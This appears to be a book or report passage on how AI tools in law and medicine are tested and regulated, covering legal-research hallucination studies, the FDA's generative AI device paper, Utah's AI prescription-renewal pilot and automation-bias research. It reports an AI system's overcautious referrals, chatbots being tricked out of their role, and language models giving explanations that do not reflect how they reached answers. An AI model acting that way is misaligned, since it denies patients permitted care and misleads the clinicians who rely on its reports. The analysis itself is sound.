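| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI seems as safe as Lexis+ AI when all answers are counted, but many of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI. Error rates in the tests of firearm examiners likewise depend on how inconclusive answers are counted.

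Answers that cited real cases were often still wrong. Westlaw's tool cited a real US Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court had held. It also claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed both errors.

The study's questions were chosen to cover different kinds of difficulty, not to match how often lawyers ask them, so its error rates may not apply to ordinary work. The study is also old, since LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test and language models have improved greatly since then. Two years after the test, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the error rate of such tools as 17% to 33%.

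In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a later comparison of three specialised legal tools, ChatGPT, and lawyers working without AI on about 200 research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. These scores also reflect the quality of the sources and the presentation, so they cannot be compared with the Stanford rates. The comparison did not include the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters tools that Magesh and colleagues had tested, but it did include a human baseline, which the Stanford study lacked. The lawyers also made many mistakes, as human reviewers had in document review.

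### A duty to check

The American Bar Association issued its main guidance in July 2024, in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion sets no maximum error rate. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The association's opinions are advisory, and each state makes its own rules. State bars in California, Florida and New York had published guidance before Opinion 512.

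Other authorities also put the responsibility on the lawyer. In June 2025 the High Court in England said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and warned that those who cite invented cases risk referral to their regulator or even contempt proceedings. UNC Law Library describes a recent state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

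A general duty has advantages. It covers new tools immediately, and a lawyer can't blame the software. One accuracy threshold would not suit both a list of ideas for an argument and a brief to the Supreme Court. Still, Pfefferkorn observes that false citations keep appearing despite ethics opinions, judges' orders and training courses.

Formal Opinion 512 also allows lawyers to rely on some AI outputs without checking every one. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts may not have to read all the contracts if the tool has already done well on a smaller set that the lawyer checked by hand. This resembles the sampling in document review, but the opinion doesn't specify the size of the smaller set. If the lawyer checked twenty summaries and found them all accurate, that result would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%.

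The opinion also allows less checking for tools designed for legal work, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with them. The Stanford results are a reason for caution, since one specialised tool hallucinated in a third of its answers. A lawyer's own experience may not reveal such errors if the lawyer never looked for them.

### Checking citations and finding omissions

The formula for when checking pays shows where this duty works well. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Looking up a case takes two minutes, reading it for the relevant point takes 20 minutes, and repeating the research to look for missing cases takes five hours. The other figures in this table are also only illustrative, although $5,000 was the fine in Mata:

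| Check | Cost | Share of errors caught | Cost of an error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | $10 | nearly 100% | $5,000 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| Does it support the point? | $100 | 80% | $5,000 | 2.5% (1 in 40) |
| Is an important case missing? | $1,500 | 50% | $50,000 | 6% (1 in 17) |

Looking up every citation is clearly worthwhile unless a tool almost never invents one. Reading the cited cases is also worthwhile if error rates are close to those in the Stanford research. A simple duty to check is therefore a good rule for what appears in the answer, provided the lawyer reads carefully enough to catch most mistakes.

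Checking citations improves the precision of legal research but not its recall, because it can't reveal a case the tool omitted. To find a missing case, the lawyer has to repeat the research that the tool was supposed to save. With these figures, repeating it is worthwhile only if the tool misses an important case more than 6% of the time, and the lawyer rarely has a measurement of that rate.

Lawyers cannot directly apply the sampling method from document review to legal research. A random sample of discarded emails works because it usually contains some of the relevant emails the tool missed. If a research tool misses one crucial decision in a database of ten million, a random sample of 2,400 has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including it. Testers would instead need questions for which experts had already agreed on the important authorities.

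By the rule of three, a tool must answer 50 varied questions without a miss to show that it misses such a case less than 6% of the time. Preparing the answers would cost about $75,000, at $1,500 each. That is a lot for a small firm, but a thousand firms sharing the test would pay only $75 each. Testers would have to run the questions again whenever the tool changed.

Document review and legal research also create different incentives. A company that searches its own email may prefer not to find the most damaging documents. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) notes that reviewers in litigation may have limited incentive to search as well as possible. Opponents know this, so they ask for samples and recall estimates, which a judge can order. In legal research, opponents have good reason to expose an invented case or point out one that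 helps their own side. They have no reason to mention a case that would have helped the other side, and that side's client may never learn that it existed.

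## Generative AI in medicine: testing a tool like a trainee doctor

A patient who asks an AI assistant about chest pain usually can't check the answer the way a lawyer can look up the cases an assistant cites. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might judge medical devices built on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The approach borrows from how medicine trains and tests doctors.

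The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper with no legal force. The agency says it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change in it, and leaves open whether current law would allow the approaches it discusses. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, goes through the paper's 30 pages and 26 questions in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

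### Testing for competence

IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, has one kind of input and only a few possible outputs, so a single trial revealed a lot about it. A medical chatbot can receive any question in any wording, and each answer depends on the conversation so far. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA thinks that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit a chatbot.

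Medicine has the same problem with doctors, because no examination can cover every patient they will meet. Examiners test a sample of knowledge and skills. Trainees then treat patients under supervision, which hospitals relax as the trainees improve. The FDA is considering a similar sequence for generative AI devices, with benchmark tests first, then confirmation in clinical settings, then continued checks while the device is in use.

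This reasoning works only if success on the tested cases predicts success on the others. It often does for doctors, since someone who knows how to reduce one drug's dose for a patient with failing kidneys has probably learned the principle. A language model may answer a difficult exam question correctly but get it wrong when a patient phrases it differently. A good exam score is therefore weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor, and the FDA's benchmarks would have to test directly whether a model still answers correctly when the wording changes.

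### Two measures of risk

The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent software gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without pointing to an action. At the next level it directs someone towards an action, then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally it acts alone.

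Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples. Advice about hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care or how to adjust an insulin dose ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

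A company could not lower its device's ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that plainly tells the patient to do something. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do.

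Aviation also ranks failures by severity, and Boeing's misclassification of MCAS showed how much can depend on the ranking. But aviation regulators set a permitted failure rate for each rank, and the FDA has not proposed any such rates.

### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not the language model inside it. This matters because instructions, databases and connected tools can change how the same model behaves. The proposed benchmark has ten elements in four groups, and the device's use and risk would determine which ones apply:

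| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Whether it refers urgent cases promptly, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Whether users can trick or gradually lead it into other tasks, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Whether it sounds confident when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
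| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether it asks the right follow-up questions before settling on an explanation |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether patients understand it, and whether it pressures them or encourages overreliance |
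| Generalisability | Consistency | Whether answers hold up across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Different groups of patients | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and reading levels |
| Acting on its own | Planning and using tools | Whether it notices failed tools and stops for a human before irreversible steps |

Several elements penalise both missed problems and false alarms. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have perfect sensitivity for emergencies but no specificity, and the FDA would count the needless visits as harm.

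Companies would set their methods and pass criteria before testing. The graders should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. A language model could also be a grader if it met the same requirement. For a set of 10,000 reports, Innolitics suggests having people grade 1,000 to train an AI grader, which would then grade the rest.

This would save a lot of work, but the human grades might not reveal which errors the AI grader tends to miss. If 1% of the reports contain a serious error, the 1,000 graded by people include only about ten such reports, too few for a good estimate of how many the AI grader misses. If it misses 40% of them, it will report an error rate of 0.6%.

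The FDA also warns about public benchmarks because a model may have seen the questions during training, most models may already score near the maximum, or the questions may not resemble the device's real work. Innolitics welcomes the prospect of a common exam because reviewers could compare devices directly. Such an exam would need a steady supply of new, secret questions, since every company would have a reason to tune its product to the old ones.

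### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results may not carry over to the clinic, so the FDA lists five ways to confirm them. They run from the least to the most rigorous, and patients' exposure to the device rises along the way:

| Method | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on records of past patients |
| Shadow deployment | Run it during real care but hide its output from those giving the care |
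| Standardised patients | Have trained actors present it with set medical problems |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its work on real cases |
| Prospective study | Enrol patients and follow what happens, sometimes with random assignment |

Each method can reveal problems that the earlier ones miss. If a chatbot asks an unexpected question, a past patient's record may not contain the answer, but an actor can supply one. An actor's health does not depend on the advice, though, so the test cannot show whether real patients would follow it.

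The FDA says that a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. This seems reasonable for low-risk software, but computer-aided mammography is a reason to be careful with software that advises doctors. Radiologists gained no measurable benefit from the mammography software, and a shadow deployment could not have shown this because they would not have seen its output.

Researchers also need a reference standard for answers that have no single correct form. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. A device might match the median clinician but fall well short of the panel, and it might still help people who otherwise could not see a clinician. The agency also asks how large the studies should be. By the rule of three, 300 varied conversations without a missed emergency would show only that the device misses fewer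 than about 1% of emergencies.

Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation largely restate the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the acceptance criteria remain undefined. The first objection is mostly right, but the ten elements do spell out what a company should validate in a conversational device. The second is more serious, because until someone sets the criteria, a company cannot know whether missing 1% of emergencies is acceptable.

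### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring of devices in use. Companies could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in the inputs or outputs. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for the monitoring, although clinicians, hospitals and insurers might have a role.

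Innolitics strongly supports the trade and says it proposed something similar to the FDA in 2024. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a device and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, but its argument is a good one for products that change often.

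Monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, clinicians review a random 1,000 of them, and an update raises the share of dangerous answers from 0.1% to 1%. Reviewers should find about ten dangerous answers in that month's sample instead of one, so they would probably notice. By then, about 1,000 patients would have received dangerous answers, 900 more than in a month before the update. That delay is too long for advice about strokes, though it may be tolerable for advice about rashes.

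The FDA is already trying a version of this trade. A pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect data from real use without the usual authorisation before sale, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

Many device makers build on a language model that another company controls and may update. The FDA therefore suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential master file, which device makers could refer to with the developer's permission. The file would contain information such as the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to prove its own product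 safe and effective.

The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", because medical devices are a small part of their business. Confidentiality might persuade some of them to disclose information, but it would also keep doctors and patients from seeing it, much as trade secrecy kept defendants from examining breath testers and DNA software until courts intervened.

### Proposals to license medical AI

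In 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a framework in *JAMA* for licensing medical AI. The FDA cites it, along with articles by Patel and Blumenthal (2026) and Freyer and colleagues (2025), in support of judging AI partly as medicine judges clinicians, and has adapted the idea to device law. A medical licence is broader than a device's intended use because it covers many kinds of clinical work. A licensing board can restrict or withdraw it.

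In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to Utah's medical board, state officials outlined how a licence for AI might work. Under one option, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, then the state would monitor it during a "digital residency", and after that the state's licensing division would enforce professional standards. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

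Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, also wants a licensing framework. In a *Health Affairs* article described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, he argues that medicine standardised training to protect patients from unproven practitioners. The same reasoning would apply to software that does a practitioner's work. A licence could also allow a system more independence in stages, instead of moving it from no use to unrestricted use in one decision.

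The comparison with a doctor is weaker after licensing. A doctor with a dangerous habit harms their own patients, while every copy of an AI system can repeat the same mistake. A developer can also replace a model overnight, so a licence would have to cover a particular version or require a new test after each update. And doctors have a personal reason to be careful because they could lose their careers, whereas for an AI system that pressure has to fall on a company.

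Licensing AI like a doctor would also be legally complicated, because American states license doctors while the federal government regulates devices. Software with a state licence might still need the FDA's permission, and each state could set a different standard.

### Decision support that needs no review

The exemption for some decision-support software comes from a 2016 law, which sets four conditions for the software:

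- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

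Suppose a program reads a patient's notes and recommends an antibiotic for pneumonia, with a link to the guideline and a list of the facts it used. A doctor can compare the recommendation with the guideline, so the program may qualify. The same program would not qualify if it advised the patient directly.

A language model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. The doctor can still check whether the evidence supports the recommendation, which matters more for the patient. Omissions are harder to spot, as they are in legal research. If the program overlooked a test result showing poor kidney function, its list of facts would look complete, and the doctor would have to read the record to find the missing result. The exemption does not require anyone to measure how many such errors doctors catch.

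### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

People who count the FDA's authorised AI devices often say that none uses generative AI, as in the September 2026 count given earlier. UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, appears to be an exception. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route in December 2025. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, its maker announced the following June that the app was the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing large language model.

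The FDA's clearance documents refer to a "Conversation Service" and never mention a language model or generative AI. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* points to a patent in which a language model runs the conversation and a separate clinical algorithm contains the dosing logic. So the FDA seems to have cleared a product that contains a language model, but it did not clear the model to decide on treatment.

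The FDA's letter and summary (2025) set out the limits. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient can speak or type to the conversational agent to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. Another part of the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules, and the agent passes it on to the patient. The software can change a dose by at most 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit.

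The agent may record a symptom but not interpret it. The software follows the clinician's plan for any symptom the plan covers. If a patient reports anything else, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc's maker provided software, cybersecurity and usability tests and compared the product with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator, but did no clinical testing. Omitting it is defensible for the calculation, which follows fixed rules much as d-Nav did. But the conversation adds a new source of error. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records 150, a correct calculation could produce too high a dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reports that users completed the critical tasks safely, but it gives no error rate for spoken entries.

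The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, such as new languages and new kinds of insulin. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. Letting a language model choose the dose would fall outside the plan.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further by allowing a trial in which AI may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. In January 2026 the state waived some of its licensing rules for the company Doctronic. The trial covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

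A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of an existing prescription. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then either recommends renewing the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

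Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The result is useful background, but planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

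The pilot removes supervision in stages, as a hospital does for a trainee. In phase 1, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. Doctors will check 10% of cases in phase 2 and random samples in phase 3, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement required a doctor to review at least the first 250 patients' prescriptions before they went to a pharmacy. Even if none of those 250 had contained a serious error, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.2%.

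Utah published results for the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
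| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Overcautious | 87 |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second opinion could reverse an objection but never an approval. Some of the objections also appear to have been sound. Both doctors objected in 3% of cases, whereas they would have done so in fewer than 1% if doctors had objected to 9% of cases at random.

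State officials told the medical board that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could not notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. The state has since started an independent evaluation, tightened its requirements on health records and removed one drug from the list.

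About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure them in later phases.

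Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news and asked the state to suspend it. The board wrote that patients who renew without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, pointing to its monthly reports and its power to cancel the pilot, and invited the board to review the data. The American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

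Doctronic replies that doctors often renew routine prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the AI's questions could improve on ordinary practice, at least for patients who would otherwise run out of medicine. The published results do not compare what happens to patients under each system. A fair test would make that comparison and include patients who go without treatment because they cannot get an appointment.

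The later phases will also need more checking than one might expect from the percentages. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 renewals, doctors would have to check about 3,000 renewals and find no serious errors. If they check 10% of cases, the AI will have handled about 30,000 renewals by then, about 27,000 of them unchecked.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned that the contract does not make clear who is accountable if an error injures a patient, and that Doctronic might later expand the system with less scrutiny. She now sits on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI. The FDA's role is also unsettled. Doctronic considers its service the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

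Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase 1. Utah has continued to add other pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 these included projects by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

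## Whether professionals catch a tool's mistakes

Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions as long as a doctor approves each one. Lawyers may use any research tool if they check the results, and aircraft engineers need not qualify an AI assistant whose code they fully review. These rules rely on reviewers to catch the tool's errors, but none of them requires anyone to measure what share the reviewers catch.

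Suppose a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The other 40% get through, so 0.8% of cases end up wrong. A better version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 20% of its errors. The other 80% get through, so 0.8% of cases still end up wrong, even though the tool makes half as many errors.

One possible cause of a low d is automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. People may accept a wrong output or miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it, as some radiologists did when mammography software left a visible lesion unmarked. Another possible cause is deskilling, the loss of the ability to do the work without the tool, which makes it harder for reviewers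 to notice the tool's mistakes.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In an early experiment from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

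| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped more in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the false mark. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

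Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, those doctors lost about 28 points on each.

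No group in that trial worked without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

### When the tool alone beats the pair

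These experiments included far more errors than a good tool would make. With ordinary output, AI often helps doctors, though they may still do worse than the AI would alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial of 50 doctors in which those given access to GPT-4 did not show significantly better diagnostic reasoning than those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials in which AI did improve doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial.

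*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.4. In the study, 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor worked on two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but leading models alone still scored higher. The chat records showed that doctors often left good suggestions out of their plans. Adding everything GPT-5.4 suggested would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's own. The scoring favoured long, explicit answers, because the automatic grader often marked a step as missing when a plan only implied it.

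Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to work out how well doctors filtered a tool's answers. In their study, 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, and could change their minds. The counts for all 736 decisions imply the following:

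| Whose answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70.8% |
| Doctor after seeing the AI's answer | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 87.5% |
| The correct one, whenever either was correct | 94.0% |

The AI was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of them, so d was about 34%. They also finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right. A reviewer can therefore add errors as well as remove them. If p is the tool's error rate and f is the share of its correct outputs that end up wrong after review, the final error rate is

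p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f.

Here, reviewers spoiled about 10% of the correct outputs, and review raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer catches 20% of its errors, review adds more errors than it removes when the reviewer spoils more than about 0.2% of the correct outputs.

These comparisons do not yet justify removing the doctor, because they favour the AI. A written test question contains all the facts needed to answer it, while in a clinic somebody has to notice that the patient is short of breath or has stopped taking a medicine. The comparisons do show that adding a qualified person is not automatically a safeguard.

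In colonoscopy, doctors have often done better with software that marks possible polyps on the screen as they inspect the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals that found a benefit for doctors at every skill level. But Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference when it tried such software, and stopped using it.

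### What makes mistakes easier to catch

A doctor can check a mark on a colonoscopy screen within seconds by looking again at the same spot. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to confirm. Omissions are especially hard to catch, as they are in legal research. They made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests of AI systems.

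Visible sources help less than one might expect. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was right 93% of the time when most doctors who rated its sources thought at least one supported the answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. Trusting a well-supported answer was therefore sensible on average. But when the AI was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, the sources made a large difference:

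| Doctor's view of the sources | Kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the AI's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The numbers are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. Still, requiring the tool to show sources would not have stopped most of the mistakes in the second row. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

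Seeing the AI's answer first also makes people, including doctors, more likely to defer to it, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. A hospital could have doctors record their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer, as Chanda and colleagues did, but that would use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Time matters because many organisations adopt AI to get through more work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time for two radiologists to read a mammogram from 21 seconds to 13. Specificity rose by 28%, but sensitivity fell by 7%. The test set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so these figures may not apply in a clinic.

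Rare errors are probably harder to catch, although the trials of faulty advice did not test this. Those trials used tools that were wrong in 30% or 50% of cases, because researchers need many errors to measure how many people notice them. A doctor who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has less reason to look closely at the next one. Under the formula for when to check, a careful check is also worth less as p falls, so a busy reviewer has good reason to check less carefully, which lowers d.

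A warning aimed at the doubtful cases could help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 doctors to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without warnings. The researchers had put errors in three of the six recommendations. The warnings included ChatGPT's usual accuracy on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each case, based on the average of ratings from three different language models. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. However, other models may spot inserted errors more easily than mistakes they would also have made.

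*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert software developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviews had drawn their attention to other parts of the code. For lawyers, the Vals AI comparison scored people and AI tools separately, so it does not show how many of a tool's errors a lawyer would catch.

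### Losing the skill to check

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After introducing the software, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

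This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before it was introduced. That could be chance, but it may also mean the patients or the workload had changed.

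Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
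| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some did few colonoscopies after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single centre, also found no decline in performance on colonoscopies done without AI. A lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is therefore possible but not established.

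Beginners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned a new task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and those who had delegated the work to the AI did worst. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment with 211 people in which those given access to an AI assistant later scored higher without it. The gains were mostly among those who had asked it to explain things. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such short experiments do not establish lasting skill loss.

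### Testing the professional and the tool together

A benchmark can measure p, and a licensing exam can measure what a professional knows, but neither measures d or f. A profession that relies on human review therefore has to test the professional and the tool together, under ordinary time pressure, and compare the result with how each performs alone.

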